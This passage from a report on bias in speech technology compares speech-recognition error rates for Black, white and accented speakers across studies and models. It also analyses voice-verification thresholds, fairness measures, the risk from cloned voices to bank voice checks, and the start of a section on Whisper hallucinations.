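The acoustic model was the remaining possible explanation. The team found 206 cases in which a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had said an identical short phrase, such as "and then a lot of the".

| System | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Difference (points) |
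|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% | 6 |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% | 10 |
| Google | 17% | 11% | 6 |
| IBM | 21% | 10% | 11 |
| Apple | 28% | 12% | 16 |

The averages are about 19% and 10%. The gap is about 10 percentage points, compared with 16 in the full interviews, although it is slightly larger as a ratio. Because the words were identical, the remaining gap must come from how the recordings sounded. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the companies had probably trained their acoustic models on too little speech from Black people, though the researchers could not inspect the training data. If so, this was representation bias, as with the smile detector, and training on more recordings of Black speakers should reduce it.

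### Cassette tapes

The sound of a recording also depends on the microphone, the room and the tape. The phrase test held the words constant but not the recording conditions, and the two groups' interviews came from different projects on opposite sides of the country. The Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette in 2004, while the others were recorded digitally from 2014 to 2017. Koenecke and colleagues reported these differences and thought them unlikely to affect their main results.

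Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, were less sure. They tested Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Its word error rate (WER) was 56% on short clips from the Princeville tapes and 25% to 27% on digital recordings of Black speakers from two places in Georgia. The team then tested Whisper on 316 utterances from a documentary, recorded with professional equipment, in which Princeville residents answer similar questions. Its WER was 29%.

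Li and colleagues call this problem confounding by provenance. Where a recording comes from affects both how people speak and the quality of the recording, so a comparison between places mixes the two effects. If the film and the tapes differed only in equipment, the equipment would account for almost half of the errors on the Princeville tapes.

They may differ in other ways, since people often speak more carefully for a film crew, and Li and colleagues accept that speaking style could matter. Their analysis of the transcripts also found that Princeville's language differed most from that of the other places, so dialect and tape quality probably both raised its error rate. Because they tested no white speakers, they could not estimate how much tape quality contributed to the racial gap. The 2020 figures show, however, that leaving out Princeville would have narrowed the gap without removing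 it. More than half of the Black speakers, 39 of 73, came from Washington, where the interviewers used digital recorders, and the median error rate there was still far above those in California.

To control for differences in region and equipment, Scott, Liang and colleagues later compared long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest who were recorded in the same way reading lists of words (*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, 2025). Across four commercial systems, as they stood in 2022, the average WER was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican American speakers. IBM's system had the same WER, 21%, for Black and white speakers.

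The study included only four speakers from each group, so one unusual voice could have changed an average noticeably. Scott and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to vowels. For example, some speakers pronounce "cot" and "caught" differently, and the software wrote their "caught" as "cot". The evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself, because the counts are tiny. Only 6 of the 1,854 errors Apple's system made on the African American speakers coincided with that vowel distinction.

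A stronger comparison comes from an American non-profit that gives online mathematics lessons to small groups of schoolchildren. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, studied 18 Black and 16 white tutors who taught through the same platform. They matched 6,286 utterances from each group by length, background noise, and the tutor's pronouns and graduation year (a stand-in for age). Whisper's word error rate was 0.48 for the Black tutors and 0.39 for the white tutors. On 3,042 pairs of identical phrases with similar noise levels, the rates were 0.58 and 0.52.

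This largely answers the objection that different recording conditions created the gap, but the gap is much smaller than in 2020, with a ratio of about 1.2 instead of 1.8. Whisper may be fairer than the older products, or the recordings may have caused some of the original gap. The tutors, mostly recent graduates teaching mathematics online, may also have used fewer features of African American English than the people of Princeville.

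A researcher who wants to know what a model has learned should remove the effect of bad equipment, but a company that wants to know whether its product will work for customers with cheap phones should leave it in, because the phones are part of the setting in which the product is used. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) warn that the recording channel can act as a proxy for a demographic group. They cite evidence that telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's.

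### Nine models in 2026

The newest recognisers feed audio into a large language model trained on huge amounts of text. Most of that text is standard written English, so researchers feared that such models would work less well for people who speak differently. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested this on nine models of three types. Wav2Vec2 turns sound directly into letters and has no language model. Three sizes of Whisper learned language only from the transcripts in their training data. The other five, from the Qwen3, Canary and Granite families, have a large language model built in.

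The study used about 43,000 utterances. About 26,470 came from Fair-Speech, a collection by Meta. According to Ginjala and colleagues, its speakers came from across the United States and all read the same sentences. The rest came from Common Voice, where volunteers contribute recordings and describe their own accents. The table gives the results for Black and white speakers on Fair-Speech, with the gap calculated in both ways.

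| Model | WER, Black | WER, white | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 41.6% | 26.3% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Whisper-small | 18.6% | 10.5% | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| Whisper-medium | 12.4% | 9.8% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.0% | 3.0% | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Canary-2.5B | 11.7% | 4.9% | 6.8 | 2.4 |
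| Granite-2B | 13.4% | 10.0% | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Granite-8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 4.5 | 1.6 |

Black speakers had the highest error rate of the seven ethnic groups in all nine models. The difference from white speakers was statistically significant in every model except Whisper-large-v3, where the margins of error overlapped (9.6% to 10.8% for Black speakers, 8.2% to 10.6% for white speakers). Any gap in that model is small, but the overlap does not prove that it performs equally well for both groups.

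Qwen3-1.7B had the lowest WER of any model for Black speakers, 8.45%, but its WER for white speakers was 2.79%. The ratio between the two, about 3, was one of the largest in the table. Wav2Vec2 had a ratio of only 1.6, but it got two in five of the Black speakers' words wrong. Ginjala and colleagues call a low ratio with high error rates "low-accuracy parity" and recommend reporting each group's error rate alongside the ratio.

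A Black customer using dictation software would get slightly fewer errors from Qwen3-1.7B than from Whisper-large-v3, even though Qwen3 has a larger accuracy gap between Black and white speakers. That gap matters more when the software transcribes job interviews, because the applicants compete with one another. Whisper would make about the same number of errors for both groups, while Qwen3 would make far fewer for white applicants than for Black applicants. An employer could therefore reasonably choose Whisper for interviews even if a phone company chose Qwen3 for dictation.

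The choice of groups also affects which model looks fairest. Ginjala and colleagues divide the error rate for the worst-served ethnic group by the rate for the best-served. Granite-8B does best on this measure among the accurate models, at 2.28. Whisper-large-v3 scores 3.13 because its error rate for Asian speakers was only 3.3%. If we compare only Black and white speakers, Whisper-large-v3 has the smallest gap of all.

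The difference in error rates between Black and white speakers narrowed with model size in two of the three families tested at more than one size. It fell from 8.1 points in the smallest Whisper model to 0.8 in the largest, and from 8.0 in the smaller Qwen3 model to 5.7 in the larger. In Granite, it rose from 3.4 in the smaller model to 4.5 in the larger. Black speakers' error rates fell with size in all three families, but in Granite white speakers' rates fell more.

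Ginjala and colleagues conclude that built-in language models do not worsen racial bias, and their test supports this for people reading aloud. But everyone read the same sentences, so nobody had the chance to say "he a pastor", and the test cannot show what such a model does with African American grammar. A model that silently changed this phrase to "he's a pastor" would make no extra errors on Fair-Speech. Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to spontaneous speech. For the same reason, we can't treat the difference between these error rates and those from the 2020 interviews as progress.

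### Accents, noise and silence

On Common Voice, larger models did not reliably transcribe different accents better. Whisper's WER for Indian-accented English fell from 17.6% in the small model to 13.2% in the medium one, then rose to 19.0% in the large one. About half of the large model's errors were insertions, many of them repeated phrases that nobody had said. Its WER for Canadian speakers was 3.6%, so its WER for the worst-served accent was 5.3 times that for the best-served. This was the widest accent gap of the nine models, although the large model had almost no gap between Black and white Americans. Qwen3-1.7B had the narrowest accent gap, with error rates between 4.4% and 8.0%.

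Ginjala and colleagues think part of the explanation is how heavily a model compresses the audio before turning it into words. Among three models of roughly similar size, the accent ratio was 1.8 for the one that compressed least and 3.3 for the one that compressed most. Compression may remove fine details of pronunciation. However, the models also learned from different data, and the ratio for ethnic groups was higher for the model that compressed least than for the one that compressed most.

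To imitate worse conditions, the team added background noise, echo or silence to the recordings, or blanked out parts of the speech, each at three levels of severity. Running nine models on two data sets under these 12 conditions meant 216 tests.

Heavy damage to the audio usually made the groups more equal. When the team blanked out 30% of the audio, the ratio between the worst-served and best-served ethnic groups fell in all nine models, because everyone's transcripts became poor. Qwen3-1.7B's overall WER, for example, rose from 4.7% to 33.9%. A lower ratio alone therefore doesn't show that a system has improved.

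Milder damage sometimes widened the gaps. Qwen3-1.7B had the most equal results across accents on clean recordings, but moderate background noise raised its WER for Indian-accented speech from 7.8% to 11.3%, while its WER for Canadian speech fell slightly. Inserting silence had the largest effect. With a silence a quarter as long as the utterance, Whisper-small's WER for African-accented speech more than quadrupled while its WER for Canadian speech barely changed, and the accent ratio rose from 3.2 to 15.0. With longer silences, the ratio fell almost to its original level.

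At the highest level of silence, Whisper-large-v3's word error rate fell from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian-accented speech but rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for speakers from England. Nobody could have predicted these results from tests on clean audio. The team damaged the audio artificially and in one way at a time, whereas a real kitchen or call centre has several kinds of damage at once. A developer would have to test recordings from the actual place to know which groups the system would recognise less accurately there.

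### More data or the right data

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for progress over a longer period. They ran 16 prominent systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight data sets of accented English that the systems' developers had not used for testing. In each data set, they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap in error rate ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish speakers, to 26, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

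The gap shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight data sets. In one of those, which covers accents from the British Isles, the gap grew again in the latest releases and was back to its historical average of about 9 points with the newest system. New systems were sometimes far worse than old ones. For speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, the error rate on one set of sentences rose by 65 points between a version of Whisper and a later Meta system built to cover more than 1,000 languages.

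Metzger and colleagues blame the tests that developers use. They counted 61 evaluations on English benchmarks in the technical reports for these systems, and only 12 took any account of different accents. Mainstream American English was always included. Developers will see before release if a new version has become worse at standard American speech, but they may never find out if it has become worse at Nkore-accented speech.

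The study is a limited test of scale because it included only 16 systems, so a slow improvement could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The systems also came from organisations with different aims, so they differed in more than size. The data sets cover second-language speakers and people from the British Isles, so they provide no direct evidence about Black Americans, for whom the larger Whisper models did narrow the gap.

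Another approach is to add training data from the people a system serves badly. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes using software that identifies dialects to choose recordings for fine-tuning, or extra training. This reduced the model's WER on African American English by 7.7% and its gap relative to mainstream American English by 38.9%. Ezema and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on about 8,000 utterances each from Black and white tutors. On a separate set of lessons, the WER fell from 0.44 to 0.35 for Black tutors and from 0.32 to 0.28 for white tutors, narrowing the gap from 12 percentage points to 7.

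Fine-tuning can also make a model much worse at transcribing kinds of recordings it wasn't fine-tuned on. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on the interview collection, its average WER on other clips from that collection fell from 34% to 27%. But its WER on the Princeville documentary rose from 29% to 82%, even though the training data included interviews from the speakers' town. A model adapted to a data set may not be adapted to the people in it, and only a test on recordings from outside the data set can show whether it is.

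These results give some support to both sides of the argument about general models. More varied data reduced the gap without a separate recogniser for each town, as defenders of general models would expect. But the developers had to know which speech was missing and find it. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 papers and found that recordings are only one source of problems. People who prepare the data may not know the dialect and may label it wrongly, and benchmarks based on standard English can hide the resulting errors.

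### What errors cost speakers

The harm a transcription error causes depends on how people use the transcript. Lin and colleagues cite automatically scored job interviews and medical dictation, where a misheard accent can lead to the wrong drug or dose.

In the tutoring programme, a second program counted good teaching habits in the transcripts, such as asking a pupil to explain an answer. Human coders found such habits in 27% of the Black tutors' utterances and 23% of the white tutors', a difference that could have been due to chance. The program found them in 26% and 22% when it used transcripts made by people, but in 20% for both groups when it used Whisper's. Speech recognition errors had erased the Black tutors' apparent lead, and anyone who checked only the final scores might have called the system fair. The non-profit used the scores to coach its staff and not to judge them, which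 limited the damage.

Speech recognition also burdens people before it produces a transcript. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 people who spoke underrepresented varieties of English. They included 86 participants in Atlanta, most of them Black, and others on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson. When a voice system failed to understand them, 83% repeated themselves. In Atlanta, 58% changed how they spoke. Of all participants, 49.8% ticked "stop using technology", as did 48% of those in Atlanta. Liang and Wassink take this to mean that these people gave up the technology completely. But all the participants had said they used voice technology regularly, so some may have meant only that they gave up on that attempt or device.

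Many participants knew that developers had not considered them, but still blamed themselves. One from Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language". A Gulf Coast participant reported that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, often failed to recognise contacts' names with Black cultural roots and called the wrong people. Even so, 76% of participants were willing to give voice recordings to improve the software. One who agreed also said that she should be paid, an issue that community data projects have had to address.

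These figures don't measure how common such experiences are. The researchers recruited through advertisements, community centres and a conference of Black engineers, and people with bad experiences may have been keener to take part. There was also no comparison group of mainstream speakers, who also repeat themselves to their phones. The interviews are more useful for identifying the kinds of harm evaluators should look for.

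WER can overstate as well as understate the harm. If someone says "on the on the rise" and the software writes "on the rise", the WER is 40%, although most readers would prefer the software's version. To see how often this happens, Li and colleagues used a program to score how close transcripts were in meaning to what the speakers had said. Of the transcripts with a WER above 30%, 77% were at least moderately similar. WER may overstate the harm for a voice assistant that needs only the gist, but it may understate the harm for a prescription, where "two tablets" is similar to "ten tablets" but gives the wrong dose.

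WER also depends on the speech that reaches the microphone. One Gulf Coast participant told Liang and Wassink, "I put on my white voice when I use it". If this works, the software's error rate on her speech is low. A company that measured WER on its customers' recordings would count her among the people it serves well, and it would have no recordings from those who had stopped using the product.

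## Voice identification for phones, banks and pensions

Speaker verification uses a person's voice to check whether they are who they say they are. Unlike speech recognition, it can turn away a bank's real customer or let in an impostor. Call centres use it to identify callers, and phones and smart speakers use it to recognise their owners. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (Hutiri and Ding, 2022) gives the example of Mexico, where pensioners can prove by telephone that they are still alive instead of travelling to an office. A phone, a bank and a pension office may need very different thresholds for accepting a voice, even if they use the same model.

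### From a recording to a decision

A customer first has to enrol. *What is Voice ID?*, a customer page from the Irish bank AIB, describes a typical routine. Staff confirm the caller's identity in the usual way, and the caller then repeats the phrase "My Voice is my Password". Software turns the recording into a voiceprint, a numerical profile of the voice. In modern systems, a neural network calculates this profile as a list of numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for recordings of the same person and different lists for different people.

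On the next call, the customer says the phrase again. The software calculates a new list and scores its similarity to the stored one. If the score is above the threshold, the system accepts the caller. Some systems need a fixed phrase like AIB's, while others work with whatever the caller says.

A customer may have a cold or a bad line, and two strangers may sound alike, so the scores of genuine callers and impostors overlap and no threshold separates them perfectly. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of impostors the system accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of genuine customers it refuses.

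False negatives can be a serious nuisance. MoneySavingExpert (2016) collected complaints from genuine customers of First Direct, a British telephone and online bank. Staff told one customer that she could solve the problem only by visiting a branch of the parent company, HSBC. Another failed the voice check while abroad without internet access and had no other way to bank.

### The price of each mistake

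Researchers often choose a threshold by calculating a detection cost, which is a weighted sum of the two error rates:

C = C_FN × P_target × FNR + C_FP × (1 − P_target) × FPR

C_FN is the cost of refusing a genuine speaker, C_FP is the cost of accepting an impostor, and P_target is the share of attempts that come from genuine speakers. The best threshold minimizes C.

Hutiri and Ding used weights from a 2019 evaluation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that has run speaker recognition tests since 1996. Both costs are 1 and P_target is 0.05, so the formula assumes that 95 of every 100 attempts come from the wrong person. This might suit an analyst searching thousands of recorded calls for one suspect. Governments funded much of the early research on speaker recognition for intelligence and policing.

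On a pension line, nearly everyone is genuine. Suppose 99% of callers are, and the pension office is choosing between two thresholds.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 2% |
| Cost with the benchmark's weights (5% genuine) | 0.0145 | 0.0485 |
| Cost on the pension line (99% genuine) | 0.0991 | 0.0203 |
| Genuine pensioners refused, out of 9,900 | 990 | 198 |
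| Impostors accepted, out of 100 | 1 | 5 |

With the benchmark's weights, A's weighted error is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0145, less than a third of B's. On the pension line, A's weighted error is almost five times B's. If the two mistakes are equally bad, B is the better choice whenever more than a third of callers are genuine.

The two errors may not be equally bad. Moving from A to B spares 792 pensioners a refusal but lets in four more impostors, so A is better only if accepting an impostor is more than 198 times as bad as refusing a pensioner. That could be true if a refused caller only has to answer three questions, but it is less plausible if she has to cross a city to keep her income.

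### Celebrities on YouTube

Hutiri and Ding studied two models that the organisers of the VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge, a popular research competition, provide as a starting point for entrants. The larger model, designed for accuracy, has 8 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The smaller has 1.4 million and runs faster, which suits phones and smart speakers. Both were trained on nearly a million clips of 5,994 speakers, of whom 61% were men and 29% were American. The test recordings came from a separate collection of 153,516 YouTube clips of 1,251 celebrities.

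For each model, Hutiri and Ding found the threshold with the lowest cost across all speakers. They then divided each group's cost at that threshold by the overall cost to get the group's gap ratio. A ratio above 1 means that the system serves the group worse than average. The table shows some results for the larger model, with error rates as multiples of a common baseline.

| Group | Speakers | Gap ratio | False positives | False negatives |
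|---|---|---|---|---|
| American men | 431 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| American women | 368 | 0.92 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| British men | 127 | 0.95 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| British women | 88 | 1.46 | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| Canadian women | 25 | 1.45 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Indian men | 15 | 1.22 | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| Norwegian men | 13 | 2.57 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| Indian women | 11 | 2.58 | 13.0 | 1.2 |

Hutiri and Ding report that Indian women had 13 times the average rate of false positives and 1.3 times the average rate of false negatives. But the baseline is almost certainly the rate for American men, the best-represented group, rather than the average. American men score exactly 1 for both errors, yet their detection cost is below the overall cost, which would be impossible if 1 were the average. The gap between them and Indian women is still large. The published detection costs imply that impostors passed as American men in about 0.1%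 of attempts and as Indian women in about 1.4%, and that the system refused about 11% of genuine attempts by American men and 14% by Indian women.

Which group is at a disadvantage depends on what the system is for. British women were about eight times as easy to impersonate as American men, but the system refused them about 40% less often. With the benchmark's weights, which mostly penalise false positives, British women are among the worse-served groups. On a pension line with the same threshold, they would be better served than American men.

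### The seven sources of harm

Hutiri and Ding concluded that all seven of Suresh and Guttag's sources of harm were present. The evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Three of the seven biases concern the data. VoxCeleb's creators collected clips automatically and kept one only if face recognition software confirmed who was speaking. Such software makes more mistakes with some groups, and anyone it failed to recognise was left out of the voice data too. Hutiri and Ding treat this as historical bias. There was also representation bias, because 64% of the test speakers were American and there were fewer women than men, with fewer clips each. Measurement bias came from the labels, because the creators used each speaker's citizenship, taken from Wikipedia, as a proxy for accent. All Indians therefore count as one group, although India has seven languages with more than 50 million native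 speakers each. Hutiri and Ding infer these problems from how the creators built the collection and did not measure how much each one contributed to the gaps.

They measured aggregation bias, the harm from treating different groups alike. They plotted false negatives against false positives at every threshold, and the curves for most groups of women lay above the overall curve. The curve for Indian women was far above it at every point, so no threshold would serve them as well as the average speaker. This kind of gap is older than neural networks. All 12 systems entered in a 2013 competition did worse on women, whose error rate was on average 49% higher than men's. The organisers attributed this to training data with two men for every woman.

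Hutiri and Ding compared the two models to check for learning bias. The larger model had the lower gap ratio for seven groups and the smaller one for ten, so neither was clearly fairer.

Evaluation bias came from the test sets. Testers give the system pairs of clips, some from one person and some from two, chosen in one of three standard ways. One set uses only the 40 speakers whose names begin with E, which is too few for a reliable result, and names also vary with language and culture. Another draws random pairs from the whole collection, so many of its two-person pairs are a man and a woman. The third, which researchers call the hard set, pairs people of the same sex and nationality, and the model made many more errors on it.

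People who share a smart speaker usually share a nationality, an accent and a home, so a developer who relied on random pairs would overestimate how well the product could tell them apart. The name "hard" is misleading here because it suggests that random pairs are the normal case. Hutiri and Ding call this reliance on random pairs deployment bias, along with the habit of keeping false positives low without considering the consequences of a refusal.

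The study tested no commercial products, and banks may use better models trained on telephone calls. Several of the groups are also tiny. The results for 88 British women are more reliable than those for 11 Indian women, and both rely on recordings of celebrities speaking on camera.

### One threshold or several

British women had many false positives and few false negatives, as we would expect if the shared threshold was too low for them. Hutiri and Ding therefore calculated how much each group would gain from its own threshold. On average, groups of women did 1.37 times as badly with the shared threshold as with their own best threshold, compared with 1.09 times for groups of men. Norwegian men, who had high rates of both errors, would gain almost nothing.

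Five Italian women, whose ratio was 2.65, raise the average for women. Without them it falls to 1.20. Hutiri and Ding also chose each group's threshold on the same recordings they used to measure the gain, so no group's measured result could get worse. The benefit on new recordings would probably be smaller.

A bank that wanted separate thresholds would have to ask callers for their sex and nationality, or guess them from the voice. Hutiri and Ding acknowledge the risk to privacy and suggest research on thresholds for individual speakers. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover people logging in to American government systems, instead require one fixed threshold for checks based on the body or behaviour, such as fingerprints. NIST considers it "not feasible" to vary the threshold by demographic group. The threshold must be strict enough that no more than one impostor in 10,000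 gets through in any group.

This protects the group that is easiest to impersonate, but everyone else has to pass a stricter check than they need. If one group's false positive rate is 13 times another's, a threshold that just meets the standard for the first will be much too strict for the second and will wrongly refuse more of its members. NIST partly addresses this by requiring an alternative way to log in. It also names sex and skin tone as the characteristics to test, which makes sense for faces and fingerprints but would miss the accents that matter for voices.

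### Testing on likely intruders

In *Design Guidelines for Inclusive Speaker Verification Evaluation Datasets*, Hutiri, Gorce and Ding (2022) proposed a way to build tests that resemble a particular use. They grade each pair of clips by difficulty. Two clips of the same person are trivial to match if they come from the same recording, because the room and microphone are identical. They are of medium difficulty if they come from different recordings. Two people are trivial to tell apart if they differ in sex and nationality, and hard if they share both. The developer then chooses a mix of grades that reflects how the product will be used. A bank would leave out pairs from the same recording, because its customers enrol in one call and return in another.

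The team found that about 12% of the genuine pairs in VoxCeleb's hard set paired two clips from the same recording. They built a new set without these pairs, with 520 genuine pairs and 520 impostor pairs for every speaker. At a false positive rate of 1%, the larger model's false negative rate rose from 5% to 15%.

Removing the trivial pairs can't explain most of this rise. Even if the model had matched all of them correctly, its error rate on the remaining pairs would have been below 6%. The new set also gave every speaker equal weight, left out speakers with too few clips and used different impostor pairs, and these changes probably mattered more. The result is good evidence that error rates depend on how a tester builds the set, but weaker evidence about which change caused the rise.

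The random choice of pairs also affects the results. When the team drew only 50 pairs per speaker, and repeated the draw five times, the worst result for Canadians was 30% higher than the best, even though the model and the speakers were the same. The team recommends using at least 500 impostor pairs per speaker.

VoxCeleb cannot provide the pairs of voices that a smart speaker's developer needs most. The most likely intruders are family members of the same sex, or colleagues if the device is in an office. On a proof-of-life line, the impostor may well be a son who wants to keep collecting his dead father's pension. A false positive rate of 1% among strangers is weak evidence of how often the system would accept a son, so the pension office would need to record some families and test the system on them.

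### Two verdicts on one system

Studies of these gaps sometimes reach opposite conclusions. Hutiri and Ding found that models did worse on women and on people from outside the United States. Another study, which used the same data for training and testing, found that models did better on women, and better on British speakers than on Americans. Hutiri, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *As Biased as You Measure*, showed that the choice of measure is part of the reason. For example, Indian men had a better than average equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false positives and false negatives are equally common) but a much worse than average detection cost.

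The team also compared two ways of summarising a whole system's gaps in one number. The fairness discrepancy rate (FDR) uses differences:

FDR = 1 − (α × largest gap in FPR + (1 − α) × largest gap in FNR)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much false positives count, and a result of 1 means that there is no gap. Normalised reliability bias (NRB) uses ratios:

NRB = average over all groups of |ln(group's error rate / average error rate)|

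Here 0 means that there is no gap.

Suppose the developer of a high-security product sets the average FPR at 0.1% and looks only at false positives (α = 1). At that setting, the team's model had an FPR of 0.5% for Indian men and close to zero for American men. The largest difference is about 0.005, so the FDR is about 0.99, which looks almost perfectly fair. But the NRB is about 0.65, as it would be if every group's rate were either about twice the average or about half of it.

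The high FDR was almost inevitable, because if every group's false positive rate is below 1%, no difference between groups can exceed 0.01 and the FDR is always above 0.99. To show that small differences can matter, the team imagined a thief who tries to unlock a stolen device once a minute. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the thief can expect to need about 17 hours, but only 3.5 hours if the device belongs to an Indian man.

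A real device would probably lock long before then. If it allowed 50 attempts, and each attempt were independent, the thief would get into a device with the average rate 5% of the time and into the Indian man's device 22% of the time. Locking makes both owners safer, but most of the gap between their risks remains.

The team recommends ratios, which seem right for rare but serious errors. But a ratio can make a trivial gap look alarming. If impostors succeed once in ten million attempts for one group and five times in ten million for another, the ratio is 5 to 1, but few customers would have reason to care. A bank can avoid this problem by publishing each group's error rates alongside any summary, as Ginjala and colleagues recommend for speech recognition.

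The creators of VoxCeleb have since retracted the data, and the team advises against using it in future because of ethical and privacy concerns.

### Shrinking a model to fit a device

Checking a owner's voice on the phone itself, rather than on a company's servers, is faster and protects privacy. But phones have limited memory and battery power, so engineers have to make the model smaller. *Tiny, Always-on and Fragile* (Hutiri, Ding and colleagues, 2022) tests how the design choices involved in shrinking a model affect the gap in accuracy between men and women. The task was keyword spotting, in which a device listens for particular words, and the recordings came from five collections of speech in languages including German, French, English and Kinyarwanda.

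They first reduced the sample rate, the number of times per second the device measures the sound, from 16,000 to 8,000. Ordinary telephone lines have traditionally used the lower rate. Accuracy fell in all five collections, and the gap usually grew, though it shrank in Kinyarwanda. A lighter network design also reduced accuracy and tended to widen the gap.

Whether the models worked better for men or women depended on the data. Those trained on German, French and English recordings from one multilingual project worked better for men, while those trained on its Kinyarwanda recordings worked better for women. On a dataset from Google, the standard network tended to work better for men and the lighter one for women. An engineer who measured the gap in the standard version and assumed the phone version would be similar could have been wrong about which sex it worked better for.

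Pruning, another way to shrink a model, removes some of the network's connections. Removing 20% or 50% of them barely changed accuracy or the gap between men and women in a typical model. Heavier pruning reduced accuracy, and the pruning settings also affected the gap. In every collection, some combinations of settings produced almost equal results for men and women. Engineers can therefore sometimes reduce a gap with little extra work by measuring it for each version they try and choosing an accurate version with a small gap.

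Keyword spotting is a different task from speaker verification, so these results only suggest what might happen in a voice check. Hutiri and Ding's comparison of the two VoxCeleb models is more direct evidence. With the smaller model, the gap between men and women was wider for British, American and Irish speakers, the same for Australians, Indians and Canadians, and narrower for Norwegians. The models also differed in their training and in the detail of their audio input, so size may not have caused these differences.

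### Cloned voices

All these false positive rates count only people who speak in their own voices. In May 2021, HSBC UK (2021) announced that 2.8 million customers were using its Voice ID and that fraudsters "can't replicate someone's voice". American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* recounts that by 2023, journalists at Vice and the *Wall Street Journal* had used AI copies of voices to get past banks' checks. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had warned bankers that it was "crazy" for some institutions to still accept a voiceprint, because AI had "fully defeated" it.

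A stricter threshold does little to stop a good voice clone. A perfect copy would get the same scores as the real customer, so on the pension line threshold A would accept it 90% of the time and threshold B 98% of the time. If ten callers used perfect clones, A would stop about one and B would probably stop none. The office would still refuse 792 more genuine pensioners with A than with B.

A bank can instead try to detect synthetic speech. A *Guardian* reporter tested a cloned voice on the telephone line of Centrelink, Australia's benefits service. Afterwards the supplier, Nuance, pointed to a claim that it could detect synthetic voices with 86% to 99% accuracy, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. If 86% is the share of clones the software catches, it misses about one in seven.

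The other option is to ask for a PIN as well as a voice. Suppose a thief knows the customer's PIN 10% of the time. With threshold B and a PIN, an ordinary impostor would succeed in 0.5% of attempts (5% × 10%), a lower rate than with threshold A alone. A perfect clone would succeed in 9.8%. The bank could then keep the more lenient voice threshold, though some customers would forget their PINs.

NIST's 2025 guidelines forbid voice comparison, but they don't apply to private banks. American Banker surveyed 125 executives at banks, credit unions and payment companies in spring 2025. A third reported that they had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes, 47% were preparing for such attacks, and 20% had no formal plan. The question covered fake video as well as voices, so the results don't show how often cloned voices defeat voice checks.

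Amazon announced that it would stop supporting its voice identification service for call centres on 20 May 2026. Cloning may have had little to do with this, since a consultant quoted in Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025) blamed Amazon's lack of effort. In its *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) notice, Microsoft announced a new voice check for call centres, due that September, with one-time passwords as an optional extra. Piedmont Advantage Credit Union told its American customers in *PACU to Implement Voice ID Authentication Soon!* that a voice check would replace security questions from the start of 2026. The Australian Taxation Office was still enrolling callers that January, according to its *Privacy notice* (2026). The Australian Government Architecture website says that Centrelink callers with a voiceprint need neither a PIN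 nor security questions, the kind of extra checks that American banks are adding.

*DRN-5929733*, an early 2026 decision by Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, concerns a First Direct customer who failed Voice ID and blamed his regional accent. The ombudsman rejected his complaint. The call had poor reception, and he had declined to answer other questions and hung up before staff could transfer him, so there were good reasons to doubt that his accent was the cause. The ombudsman also accepted that Voice ID "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN", although journalists had successfully imitated voices three years earlier.

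Relying on a confidential explanation from the bank, she concluded that regional accents should not prevent verification. Her decision cites no error rates for different accents. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6253088*, from the same year, another ombudsman accepted that voice recognition is "not suitable or effective for every customer" and that Halifax, another British bank, need not explain why it had refused to enrol a man. An ombudsman cannot work out from a single call how often genuine customers with different accents fail verification. Banks have good reason to hide details that would help thieves, but a regulator could ask them for these figures in confidence.

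## Transcription software that invents text when speakers pause

If transcription software adds an invented sentence to a patient's medical notes, she and her next doctor may never find out. Engineers call this invented text a hallucination. The best-known examples come from OpenAI's Whisper, which companies have built into note-taking tools for hospitals.

### How a pause becomes a sentence

Whisper has two parts. An encoder turns up to 30 seconds of sound into lists of numbers, and a decoder writes the transcript one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step the decoder calculates how likely every possible next word is, given the sound and the words it has already written:

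P(text | audio) = P(w₁ | audio) × P(w₂ | w₁, audio) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, audio) × …

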